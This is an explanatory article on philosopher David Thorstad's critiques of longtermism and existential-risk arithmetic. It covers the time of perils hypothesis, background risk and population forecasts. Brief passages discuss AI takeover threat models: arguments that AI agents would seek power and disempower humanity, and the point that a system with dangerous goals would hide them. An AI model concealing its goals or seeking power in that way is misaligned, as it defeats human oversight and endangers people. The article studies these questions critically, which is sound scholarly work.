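# David Thorstad's "Academic papers" series on longtermism, existential risk and the singularity hypothesis

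## The series, its author and its readers

David Thorstad is a philosopher at Vanderbilt University whose blog, Reflective Altruism, criticizes some central ideas of the effective altruism movement. Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good, and then do it. In the movement's early years that often meant buying malaria nets. Many of its donors and researchers have since turned to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of permanently and drastically destroying humanity's potential. Thorstad thinks the case for this turn is much weaker than its supporters believe. He has argued this in several papers for philosophy journals, and in the blog's "Academic papers" series he explains those papers to people who don't read such journals.

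The idea behind the turn is longtermism, which *The scope of longtermism* defines as the view that, across a wide range of decisions, the best option is the one with the best effects on the long-term future. The philosopher William MacAskill, whose 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* brought the view to a wide public, puts forward a milder version, that the long-term future should be an important moral priority. Thorstad told the podcast Into AI Safety in October 2025 that he generally criticizes a stronger claim, that improving the long-term future is by far the most important thing to do now. He has fewer disagreements with weaker versions.

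Longtermists usually argue in terms of expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Suppose that 10^40 people could live in the future, a figure Thorstad used in the same interview, and that some project has a 1 in 10^20 chance of bringing that future about. Its expected value is 10^40 × 10^−20 = 10^20 lives. No charity that saves lives today, at around $5,000 each, comes anywhere near that. People compare numbers this large in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If the estimate were 1,000 times too high, it would be off by three orders of magnitude, and the project's expected value would still be far higher than the charity's after the correction.

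### From "Ineffective" to "Reflective" Altruism

Thorstad finished a doctorate in philosophy at Harvard in May 2020. That July he joined the Global Priorities Institute, a research institute founded at Oxford in 2018 that studied how to do the most good from an impartial point of view. He told Into AI Safety that working on longtermism was part of his postdoctoral post there with Hilary Greaves, one of the view's leading defenders. His other subject is bounded rationality, the study of what rationality requires of agents with human limits. He moved to Vanderbilt in August 2023 and later edited *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) with Greaves and Jacob Barrett. The volume includes "The Case for Strong Longtermism", by Greaves and MacAskill, whose conclusion he disputes.

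Thorstad started the blog in 2022, while still at Oxford, and called it Ineffective Altruism. Some readers thought the name mocked the movement, which he had not intended, and it overlapped with earlier online arguments that he wanted to stay out of. An early commenter also complained that a blog that relied so heavily on effective altruists' own research into climate change should not have that title. Within about five months, Thorstad had renamed it Reflective Altruism. He had planned to publish two or three short posts a week, but readers preferred fewer, longer ones, so he switched to one a week, often of 3,000 to 5,000 words, and in 2024 to one every two weeks.

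"Academic papers" was one of the blog's original four series. Other series cover billionaire philanthropy, the movement's habits of reasoning, and risk estimates that Thorstad considers exaggerated. As he added sub-series on more of his own papers, he began to list each as a separate series.

### The papers

In the working paper *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) extended a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski to examine the effect of high levels of risk on the value of reducing risk. *Philosophy and Public Affairs* published it in 2023 as *High risk, low reward*, and it was the first of the series' papers to appear in a journal. *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* discusses a problem from that paper and two others. *Against the singularity hypothesis* concerns the claim that self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until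 it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. *The scope of longtermism* concerns how often longtermists are right about what to do.

| Sub-series | Paper and journal | Parts | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils | *High risk, low reward*, *Philosophy and Public Affairs*, 2023 | 9 | If existential risk is high, is it more valuable to reduce it, or less? |
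| Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk | Same title, *Ethics*, 2024 | 5 | Which errors inflate estimates of the value of reducing existential risk? |
| Against the singularity hypothesis | Same title, *Philosophical Studies*, 2024 | 6 | Is there good reason to expect a rapid intelligence explosion? |
| The scope of longtermism | Same title, *Australasian Journal of Philosophy*, forthcoming | 3 by December 2024, apparently more since | In how many decisions is the best option the one that is best for the long-term future? |

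The first three parts on the scope of longtermism cover about half of that paper, and Thorstad hoped to finish the rest in 2025. He seems to have made some progress, because a forum user quoted a newer post of his on the subject that May.

Thorstad also planned a series on a fifth paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), which examines mathematical results that some researchers offer as proof that AI systems will tend to seek power. By June 2026 he had a broader paper on the same topic that also covers the informal arguments. He planned another series, "Getting it right", to praise things that effective altruists do well. It appears to include a post on criticism, possibly its first.

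Thorstad is also drawing on the papers for a book, *Beyond Longtermism*, which was still in progress in October 2025. He told Into AI Safety that he distrusts "one shot objections", which rest the whole case against longtermism on one supposedly fatal flaw. He thinks longtermism initially looks strong, so any single objection that could defeat it must make a very bold claim. He would rather combine many modest objections that most people could accept, each of which lowers longtermists' estimates by some orders of magnitude. He plans to end the book with a short case for work on nearer-term problems.

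### Arguing from shared premises

Most philosophical critics of longtermism attack its ethics, but Thorstad accepts, or is sympathetic to, nearly all of it. He has said this about consequentialism (what matters about an act is how good its consequences are), totalism (more good lives make a better world), the maximization of expected value, and even fanaticism. Fanaticism, as a technical term, means that a gamble with any chance of success, however tiny, is better than any given sure benefit if the prize is great enough. Longtermists rely on these premises, and when Thorstad arrived in Oxford in 2020, many people there thought that the premises led almost inevitably to longtermism.

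Thorstad disputes longtermists' empirical claims and arithmetic, which makes his objections hard for them to dismiss. If a calculation leaves out a risk, or a forecast lacks support, then by their own principles longtermists should lower their estimate. They can more easily set aside the view that we owe little to people who don't yet exist, because it starts from a different moral premise.

Thorstad's newest paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), disputes the argument that artificial agents will seek power and permanently disempower humanity in the process. One could resist this argument by denying that a future without humans would be a catastrophe, for instance because adding happy people does not make the world better. Thorstad mentions this response but instead challenges the instrumental convergence thesis, roughly the idea that power helps with so many different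 goals that agents of many kinds will pursue it. He grants that power is useful but denies that agents will therefore pursue it, because they have several goals at once. Money would help with many of his own aims, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, since he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Showing that agents would seek some power is also far from enough, because the argument requires a wide range of agents to pursue it to a degree that would, if they succeeded, permanently end humanity's control over its future.

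Some of Thorstad's evidence is thin. Defenders of the argument point to simple systems that learned the wrong goal, such as an agent that learned to collect keys when its task was to open chests. Thorstad replies that modern language models understand instructions and morality much better than that. He told GPT-4o to imagine itself a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But such an answer is weak evidence of how a model would act when working alone, and Thorstad acknowledges in the same paper that a system with dangerous goals would have an incentive to conceal them. His bank-robbery argument, which doesn't depend on the chatbot's answer, is stronger.

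Sharing the longtermists' premises also has a drawback. Anyone who accepts fanaticism can't dismiss a hypothesis just by showing it is unlikely, because an unlikely hypothesis with enough at stake can still dominate the calculation. The philosopher Richard Chappell (2025) bases a reply on this in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, arguing that, given how uncertain the future is, even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to take them seriously. Thorstad answered in the tenth part of Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics* series, where he named the move "the nontrivial probability gambit".

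By then Thorstad had become less sure about fanaticism. He told Into AI Safety that he did not know where he stood on it and that, in fairness to his opponents, it is very hard to find a decision theory that avoids it. One could cap how good a world can be, but this can give results that look arbitrary. If a world with ten billion people were already half as good as possible, adding another 10^297 people could do no more good than the first ten billion did.

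### Two audiences

The papers' first readers are academic philosophers, whose most common complaint is that Thorstad takes longtermists too seriously. According to Thorstad, journals most often reject his papers on effective altruism because editors or referees consider the views he criticizes too poor to be worth discussing. An editor at the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* rejected the paper on power-seeking theorems partly for this reason, and worried that publishing a critique could make the arguments seem legitimate. A referee for *Mistakes in the moral mathematics* wanted a stronger conclusion. Thorstad's draft said that, under many assumptions, corrected estimates of the value of reducing existential risk would be far from astronomical, whereas the published version says that, under many assumptions, short-term projects do better.

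Effective altruists who read the papers like to attach a probability to every claim, but Thorstad doesn't give his. He calls the arguments for a hypothesis "inconclusive" and leaves readers to decide how improbable it is. He explains that a philosophy referee would strike out any number that the paper had not justified. That is a fair account of how journals work, but longtermists still lack the probability they need for an expected value calculation, and much of the argument between the two sides concerns this missing number.

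Effective altruists have nonetheless praised and funded Thorstad's work. Commenters on the movement's main forum have called the blog the best criticism of effective altruism they know. In 2023 Thorstad asked for $1,000 on Manifund, a website where donors fund small projects, to pay for two years of web hosting, Twitter and text-to-speech software. He warned potential donors that if they thought near-term existential risk very high, "I might be among the worst people ever born." Austin Chen of Manifund gave about $2,000 within twelve hours. Chen wrote that he had many disagreements with the blog but that it helps to keep longtermist causes honest, and then wondered whether he had been too hasty to give so much. Thorstad has also received larger sums. Effective altruist money was the main funding for his Oxford post, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which draws on Silicon Valley wealth,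 paid for his work on power-seeking.

In May 2025 David Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, asked the forum whether any leading organization, or at least any leading longtermist, had answered Thorstad in something more substantial than a comment. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, had by then put almost all its effort into AI risk, partly for longtermist reasons, and Open Philanthropy, a major funder, was spending heavily on projects that might be top priorities only if longtermism is true. Mathers wrote that there was little point in inviting serious criticism if people then mostly ignored it. He also cautioned that Thorstad has probably not looked as hard for errors that make longtermists' estimates too low as for errors that make them too high.

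Nobody in the discussion produced an official reply. One participant linked to a forum comment by the researcher Carl Shulman. The philosopher Leonard Dung suggested a paper by Christian Tarsney that is older than Thorstad's posts, and granted that it doesn't really refute them. Another participant pointed to modeling by Rethink Priorities, a research organization within the movement. The organization's *Charting the precipice* (2023) examines an idea central to much of Thorstad's argument, that risk is high now but will later fall to a very low level. However, it came out well before Mathers asked.

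Philip Trammell, an economist affiliated with the Global Priorities Institute who knows Thorstad well, gave two explanations for the silence in Mathers's thread. The first was that, as far as he could see, every important argument in Thorstad's papers on longtermism had already been refuted before Thorstad wrote it. He thought specialists therefore skim the papers, find nothing new and move on, while newcomers see no reply and assume that none exists. His example was the scope paper, which he thought was refuted by Greaves and MacAskill's earlier case for donating to asteroid monitoring.

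Trammell gave a second explanation six days later, after a user called JWS had argued that longtermism was simply losing momentum. The top eight posts under the forum's longtermism tag were all about three years old, and JWS blamed a hostile reception among intellectuals in 2022 and the collapse in the same year of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's big donors. Trammell thought FTX had played only a small part. He said that by the time a response to Thorstad was clearly worth writing, most of the few people who had worked on the case for longtermism had left the subject, chiefly because rapid progress in AI had convinced them that philosophical work on AI was more valuable.

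The second explanation is more believable. Trammell supported the first with a detailed argument about only one paper, and he later conceded that some novel arguments had appeared since. Researchers in a small field who had moved on to other work would leave good and bad criticism equally unanswered, so the lack of replies is weak evidence about whether Thorstad is right.

Some individuals have since replied. Chappell's reply appeared in October 2025. In December the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, praised Thorstad's objections as consistently thoughtful before disputing them. No leading organization seems to have replied, and the Global Priorities Institute, an obvious place for a reply, closed about ten weeks after Mathers asked his question.

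## Why high existential risk can lower the value of reducing it

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that high existential risk makes it harder to defend the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best available ways to reduce existential risk have astronomically high value, because a world that will probably end soon has less of a future to save. He calls the view that risk this century is very high "existential risk pessimism" and takes 20% as his example. Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over about a century at one in six, and participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophes gave a median estimate of 19% for human extinction by 2100. Many pessimists also accept the astronomical value thesis, and many longtermists reason that a larger existential risk gives people more reason to act.

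### The Simple Model

Thorstad starts from a model of Ord's. Every century of human life has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of catastrophe, r. A catastrophe means extinction, so nothing of value follows it. Humanity gets through this century with probability 1 − r, through this one and the next with probability (1 − r)^2, and so on, which makes the expected value of the future

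v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century the future is worth 4v. At 0.1% it is worth 999v.

Suppose a project cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves all later risk unchanged. The chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. A world that survives gains this century's v plus a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The project is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on r. When risk is higher, cutting it by a tenth is more likely to save the world, but the saved world lasts proportionally less time on average. A 10% cut is worth a tenth of v whether the risk is 20% or 0.2%, and even removing all of this century's risk is worth only v.

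The r in the model covers every threat at once, so a project that deals with one threat still leaves the background risk, the existential risk that remains from all other sources. Ord puts the risk from AI at 10% and the other main risks of human origin at nearly 9% together. If someone ended the AI threat for good and the rest continued at 9% per century, the future would be worth about ten centuries. (Ord himself expects the risk to fall.)

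Thorstad tries several changes that might help the pessimist. One is to measure risk reduction in percentage points instead of fractions, since going from 20% to 10% is surely harder than going from 2% to 1%. This makes the pessimist's problem worse, because removing one percentage point is worth 0.05v when the risk is 20% and 0.5v when it is 2%. Another is to suppose that the project lowers risk in every future century as well as this one. At r = 20%, a 10% cut in every century is worth five-ninths of v, and even a 90% cut is worth only 45v.

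Future centuries might also be better than this one, with more people living longer and happier lives. If value grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth 10v, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 0.5v if risk is 20% per century and 50v if it is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of time, the figures are 4.5v and 49,950v, and with the cube they are 60.5v and about 75 million v. Growth makes reducing risk more valuable in both cases, but much more so for optimists, who think risk is low.

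This result is less robust than the others because it depends on the shape of the growth. On Thorstad's curves, value grows slowly at first, and at 20% risk few worlds last long enough to reach the steep part. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that value might climb quickly and then level off, perhaps at more than a billion times today's value per century, once civilization uses much more of the sun's energy. If a plateau of a billion v began in the third century, a 10% cut would be worth about 64 million v, even with the risk at 20% forever. Thorstad replied that he had not considered growth of this kind. He does discuss exponential growth, which at 20% risk makes the future infinitely valuable if each century is at least 25% better than the last. He reasonably objects that such growth can't continue forever, but a plateau needs only a burst of growth. A pessimist can therefore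 defend the value of reducing risk by appealing to a much richer near future instead of a safer one, though Thorstad's doubts about large future populations count against that.

### The time of perils

Most pessimists don't expect today's danger to last. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined civilizations that gain the power to destroy themselves before they learn to control it, and called this stage the time of perils. The time of perils hypothesis is the claim that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period. Thorstad considers it the best way to combine pessimism with the astronomical value thesis.

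In his model the risk is r for N centuries and a much lower r_l after that. The safe future, once reached, is worth S = v(1 − r_l)/r_l. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × S.

The part before the plus sign is the gain within the dangerous period, and it is always less than v. After the plus sign, f × r is the extra chance of surviving this century, (1 − r)^(N−1) is the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries, and S is the value of the future after them.

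If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, the value of the safe future, S, is 999v. Cutting the first century's risk by a tenth is then worth 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 999v, or about 16v. (The text of the paper's penultimate draft gives 160 for this case, but its table and formula both give 16.) With 50 dangerous centuries, the chance of surviving the other 49 is about 1 in 56,000, and the same cut is worth 0.1v, the same as if there were no safe future.

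| Risk per century after the danger | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v | 0.1v |

The hypothesis must therefore include both a short dangerous period and very low risk afterwards. Thorstad illustrates the need for a short period with a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend and a long, happy life to look forward to if they survive. That person should spend heavily on surviving. Someone who faces the same odds every day for a year will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

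If both conditions hold, higher risk does make reducing it more valuable, as intuition suggests. With two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1% per century, cutting this century's risk by 10% is worth 16v if that risk is 20%, and about 2v if it is 2%. A forum reader worked out that, for the value that comes from the safe future, higher risk raises the value of reducing it as long as the number of dangerous centuries, N, is less than 1/r, which is 600 years on Ord's estimate. So pessimism weakens the case for reducing risk only if the danger lasts, and Thorstad needs to show that the reasons for expecting it to end are poor.

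### Wisdom, wealth and space

Sagan was hopeful because humanity might become wise enough to handle its power. Ord develops this idea by treating humanity as a single agent in its youth, which could acquire virtues such as patience and unity even if individual people don't change much. Thorstad mainly objects that neither explains how this would happen quickly or lower risk by so much. He then considers unity and patience in turn. For a country with 5% of the world's people, uniting humanity would multiply both the population its government looks after and the importance of preventing extinction by twenty. For India and China, which each have more than 15%, the factor would be less than seven. More patient institutions, such as commissioners for future generations, are also possible, but voters would probably reject a government far more patient than they are.

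The calculation about unity is too simple, because it measures only how much more a world government would care about preventing extinction. A twentyfold increase in concern could reduce risk by much more or much less than a factor of twenty. Unity would also stop countries from leaving the work to one another, a problem Thorstad himself lists as an obstacle to safety. Still, he is right that Sagan and Ord offer little more than hope on this point.

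Economists have proposed that pollution first rises and then falls as a country gets richer, a pattern called an environmental Kuznets curve. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential risk and growth* (2020) makes a more precise argument by extending this idea to existential risk. In his model, workers and researchers produce either consumer goods or safety, and risk rises with consumption and falls with safety. As people get richer, they value extra purchases less and staying alive more, so a society that allocates its resources optimally shifts more and more of them to safety. If safety measures work well enough compared with the harm from consumption, risk eventually falls towards zero fast enough to give humanity a real chance of lasting billions of years.

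Thorstad calls this one of the best arguments for the hypothesis, but questions whether it fits the risks that pessimists fear. Consumption drives climate change, but engineered pandemics and rogue AI come from new technology. One can't just replace consumption with technology in the equations, because technology helps to produce both consumer goods and safety, and Aschenbrenner's proofs don't cover that case. Safety research can also be dangerous. Ord opposes research into deflecting asteroids because the same methods could steer one towards Earth. The most damaging objection is that the model assumes society allocates its resources optimally, whereas pessimists complain that our society spends far too little on existential risk.

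The remaining argument is that humanity will be safe once it has settled other planets, because no single disaster could then reach everyone. Thorstad accepts this for natural disasters such as asteroid strikes, but Ord puts the total risk from natural disasters at only 1 in 10,000 over the next century. Settling Mars would give much less protection against a superintelligent machine or a deliberately spread virus. Distance might protect people in other star systems, but Thorstad expects settling those systems to take many millennia, and at a 20% risk per century humanity has about a 1% chance of lasting 2,000 years.

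Matthew Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that a hostile AI or a dangerous ideology can spread by radio only to people who are listening. Some settlers would leave Earth to get away from the rest of humanity, and would cut off contact. With enough settlements, humanity could have a large future even if only a minority of them survived. Commenting on his post, a user called titotal answered that a hostile AI could send a probe, which is much easier than sending colonists. Another commenter, Kai Williams, doubted that a colony could survive without advanced technology or, for some time, without supplies from Earth. Rendall thought that defenders would have the advantage over such distances. His argument makes it plausible that someone would survive somewhere, but it does little to show that this could happen soon, which the model also requires.

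*High risk, low reward* leaves out the argument that many of its critics find most convincing. They argue that advanced AI might end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilization under the control of a single agent able to manage all the other risks. Thorstad explains in a footnote that this raises too many questions about AI for one paper. He has said on the forum that the AI argument matters even more if the others fail, and his doubts about rapid self-improvement are relevant to it. But the omission is large, because AI accounts for more than half of Ord's estimate of total risk and, as one forum reader remarked, an AI powerful enough to kill people on every planet could also protect them if it shared human goals.

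### Whether risk stays constant

In a broader reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, published a week after his post on space, Rendall disputes the assumption that the risk is constant. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, allowed for a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. Rendall finds the implied 90% chance of surviving a century plausible. But at the same rate, humanity has less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years, which he thinks is much too low.

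He takes part of his explanation from Owen Cotton-Barratt, who distinguishes state risks, such as nuclear war, which continue for as long as the weapons exist, from transition risks, which humanity runs only once. The arrival of superintelligent AI may be a transition risk. Cotton-Barratt compares this kind of risk to the chance that a sailor falls overboard while putting up a sail. Suppose that the transition carries a 50% risk, that there is no other risk, and that nobody knows in which century the transition will come. On his assumptions, the risk is about 16% in the next century and still about 0.01% in a century 10,000 years away. There is no date by which the danger has clearly passed, but humanity still has an even chance of an indefinitely long future. Titotal objected that the arrival of nuclear weapons was also a transition, and that it left a lasting risk.

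Rendall adds that some suspected threats may not exist. If superintelligence is impossible, for example, it poses no risk in any century. Another forum commenter made the related argument that a civilization that has survived 79 centuries probably didn't face a 10% risk in each one, so it should expect a lower risk in the 80th.

These are good reasons to expect a longer future, but some of them don't make it more valuable to reduce risk today. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% in every century or 0.1% in every century. The expected future is worth about 500v, nearly all of it from the safer possibility. Yet cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth only 0.1v, because that is its value in both cases. A longtermist who multiplies the high risk in one kind of world by the long future in the other has counted lives that the project can't save. Similarly, if superintelligence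 is impossible, the future may well be long, but not because of work on AI safety. The longtermist needs a world that is in danger now and safe later, as in Cotton-Barratt's example.

Carl Shulman argued on the forum that such a world is likely. If civilization survives the next few centuries, he expects cheap detection and sterilization to defeat biological threats, local manufacturing to make economies easier to rebuild, and space colonies to protect against local disasters. AI systems that share human goals could block those that don't, and could enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He puts the chance of reaching such a robust state above 50%. Even if the chance is lower, he argues, longtermists only have to multiply the value of that future by the probability once, whereas a constant risk compounds every century.

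This is a list of mechanisms, not a developed argument, and its most important parts depend on AI. It also has to show that risk would stay low once it fell. Thorstad pointed out in the same discussion that risk might fall and then occasionally flare up, since there will be new weapons and more reckless leaders. If risk settled at 0.01% per century but returned to 20% for one century in every twenty, the safe future would be worth about 100v instead of 10,000v. If that future began after two dangerous centuries, the value of cutting today's risk by 10% would fall from 160v to about 1.6v. Shulman's permanent enforcement would prevent such flare-ups, but ordinary institutions probably would not.

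### The nontrivial probability gambit

Nobody can be sure which of these futures will happen, and the critics think this uncertainty favors them. In his working paper, Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" in the abstract and the arguments for it "inconclusive" in the conclusion. Neither claim is enough if, as Chappell argues, even a 1% chance of enormous stakes matters. Rendall would put the chance that something secures humanity's long-term survival at 5% or 10%. Bentham's Bulldog supposes a 10% chance that near-zero risk is achievable and a 10% chance that nothing else kills humanity first. Together these reduce the value of preventing a catastrophe by a factor of 100, which barely matters if 10^52 lives are at stake.

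The value that a 1% chance of a safe future restores depends on how low the later risk is. With two dangerous centuries and a later risk of 0.01%, that chance is worth only 1.6v, but if the later risk is one in a million, it is worth 160v.

In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad replies that a probability needs an argument behind it. Anyone can name an outcome with enormous stakes, such as his "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever. He would give that a probability below 10^−100. The version of the time of perils that longtermists need combines several strong claims. It says that risk is now 10% to 20% per century, that it will drop by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and that it will stay there without exception for perhaps a million or a billion years. Since most detailed stories about the future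 must be false, Thorstad thinks each should start with a tiny probability until someone gives good evidence for it. In an earlier forum discussion, he suggested that without such evidence the time of perils hypothesis might deserve a probability of less than one in a million, or even one in a billion.

That is hard to justify. One forum commenter pointed out that the pessimist has already accepted the surprising claim that risk has risen sharply from a low level. The remaining question is whether it stays high or comes down again, and neither answer looks a million times more likely than the other. Others replied that risk could also swing up and down or wander at random, and the commenter then conceded that such considerations might reduce the probability to between 10% and 0.1%. The comparison with carols is also weak because people want to avoid extinction and will work to prevent it,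 whereas nobody is trying to bring about the time of carols.

In a comment on Chappell's post, Toby Crisford tried a different defense of low probabilities. He argued that anyone who gives the time of perils a 10% chance must also think extinction in some distant century extremely unlikely, which sounds just as overconfident. He soon withdrew this after realizing that if the risk in the Nth century is only about 1/N, the expected value of the future is infinite, and nobody has to believe in an implausibly low risk at any point. But the expected value grows so slowly over time that this does little to help the longtermist. If risk starts at one in five and falls to one in six, one in seven and so on, the next billion years are worth only about 58v, and a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth about 1.5v. Unless later centuries are much more valuable than this one, Thorstad is right to ask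 for a steep fall in risk.

His other reply is that longtermists weaken their case each time they repeat this move. He calls his own strategy "shedding zeroes". Suppose that the best longtermist project is initially judged 10^15 times better than the best alternative. Giving the time of perils a probability of 10^−5 leaves it 10^10 times better. Doubts about whether the future will be good, or whether expected value is the right guide, reduce the advantage further. Longtermists can answer each doubt by saying that their view still has some chance of being correct, but each such answer reduces the advantage by orders of magnitude. Repeated discounts also make the position more fanatical. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill defend longtermism partly on the ground that its probabilities aren't extreme, citing at least a 1 in 100,000 chance that $1 billion of well-directed spending would prevent an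 AI catastrophe. If the benefit also requires a time of perils and several disputed philosophical claims, the combined probability could fall below the level at which even tolerant critics of fanaticism would ignore it. The philosopher Bradley Monton sets that level at 5 × 10^−16.

Chappell answered that Thorstad had misread him, and that he had offered the 1% to illustrate how expected value works, not to persuade anyone who considers the hypothesis negligible. He also denied that Thorstad's starting probabilities deserve any special status. He wrote that treating one's own view as correct until the other side provides "extensive argument" is "just stacking the deck". Reasonable people disagree about what is implausible, he argued, and he finds it implausible to be nearly certain that nobody will settle other star systems within two thousand years.

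Thorstad accepts expected value reasoning for the sake of argument, so he can't show that reducing existential risk has modest value just by calling the case for lasting safety inconclusive. He has to show that lasting safety is extremely unlikely. Longtermists who want to move money from malaria nets to existential risk have to justify a higher probability, and to justify it for the demanding version of the hypothesis, in which the danger is short and the safety permanent. As a commenter on Bentham's Bulldog's post observed, it is no longer enough that a technology is dangerous and the future could be large. The same technology may also have to remove nearly every other risk, and donors who doubt that superintelligence is coming have little reason to believe it will.

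Shulman and Cotton-Barratt have at least given reasons of the right kind, mostly involving AI, and *High risk, low reward* doesn't answer them. Nor does it show that their conclusion deserves a probability below, say, one in a thousand. At that probability, longtermists' estimates of the value of reducing existential risk shrink a thousandfold. Their case survives only if the original estimates were large enough and correcting other errors doesn't eliminate the remaining value.

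## Errors in valuing the future, and how many decisions longtermism covers

In a 2013 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposed that a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, which makes 10^16 future lives. He concluded that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives, since 10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), the working-paper version of his *Ethics* article, Thorstad identifies three errors in such calculations.

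### Cumulative risk

Bostrom's 10^−8 is a change in cumulative risk, the chance that a catastrophe happens at some point in the billion years. But people can mostly affect only the risk in their own century and perhaps the next few. To have even odds of surviving a billion years, or ten million centuries, humanity would need an average risk of about 7 in 100 million per century. Seven centuries at a 10% risk would bring the odds below even, even if the rest carried no risk.

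For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, a constant existential risk would have to be about 1.8 in a million per century by Thorstad's formula, though he gives 1.6. Many longtermists think this century's risk is 15% to 20%, around 100,000 times higher. A change that looks tiny in Bostrom's terms could therefore mean cutting the risk in every century by that factor. No generation can do that alone. It would have to rely on thousands of later generations to make sacrifices for safety that mostly benefits people born after them, and it could not punish those that refused.

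This calculation assumes that the risk is the same in every century. A reader, Dan_Keys, offered a different model in a comment on Eevee and Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), a forum post that reproduces the first part of the blog series. In this model, humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 1 in 10,000 chance of lasting a billion years. Achieving Bostrom's gain then requires raising the first chance from 1% to only 1.01%. Thorstad replied that a constant rate is a fair average if risk doesn't vary much between centuries, and that anyone who expects risk to fall has to argue that it will, as well as model it.

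Both models require multiplying a cut in this century's risk by the chance of surviving all later centuries. If that chance is 10%, achieving Bostrom's gain requires cutting this century's risk by one hundred-thousandth of a percentage point, which is still tiny. If risk stays at 20% forever, even eliminating this century's risk isn't enough. Thorstad is right that the multiplication is necessary, but how much it matters depends on the time of perils hypothesis.

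### A corrected estimate

The second mistake is to ignore background risk. Thorstad shows how this mistake affects a widely cited 2017 estimate by the biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They considered spending $250 billion to cut the risk of an extinction-level biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed that without a catastrophe, ten billion people would live on Earth for another million years, so a catastrophe would destroy 10^16 years of life. They estimated the number of catastrophes per century by three methods, which gave three ranges for the cost of saving a year of life. The corrected figures below assume a total existential risk of 20% per century.

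| Catastrophes per century | Published cost | With background risk | With risk cut in this century only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 to 0.02 | $0.125–5 | $50–200 | $250–1,000 |
| 0.0000016 to 0.00008 | $31–1,600 | $12,500–625,000 | $60,000–3.1 million |
| 0.00005 to 0.00014 | $18–50 | $7,100–20,000 | $35,000–100,000 |

(Going by the catastrophe rates in the first row, the $5 should be $0.50.) The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. Two of the three published ranges are entirely below $100, but after both corrections all three are above it.

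The figures in the last column are about 2,000 times the published ones because Millett and Snyder-Beattie count a prevented catastrophe as saving 10,000 centuries of human life, but at a constant 20% risk it saves only five on average. The figures in the middle column are lower because Thorstad assumes for them that the money reduces biological risk in every future century. The original formula doesn't seem to require this assumption, since it includes only one century's catastrophes.

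The result is sensitive to the total risk. At 1% per century, the first method gives a cost of $50 or less even after both corrections, while the other two still give at least $1,800. If risk instead fell to 0.01% after two centuries at 20%, the costs would be only about twice the published ones.

### How many people there will be

The third mistake is to assume that the population will grow until it fills the available resources. Longtermists often multiply the number of people a region could support by how long humanity might live there. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill uses one stick figure for every ten billion people. The people who have lived so far make up about ten figures. If ten billion people live on Earth at a time for the next 500 million years, they will add five million more.

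Before industrialization, people generally wanted more children than they could feed, so more food soon meant more people, but people in rich countries today could feed many more children than they have. The world's average fertility has fallen from over five children per woman in 1965 to around 2.3. In 2022 it was 1.8 in the United States, 1.3 in Italy and 1.1 in South Korea, all below the roughly two needed to keep a population stable. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculated that if world fertility settled at 1.66, at most 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, even with no risk of extinction. At 1.8, the total would still be only about 30 billion.

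If that is right, preventing extinction saves far fewer lives than longtermists suppose, and encouraging people to have children might do more good. Thorstad also cites work suggesting that a major war or famine could reduce the number of future people by 1% to 10% as much as extinction would.

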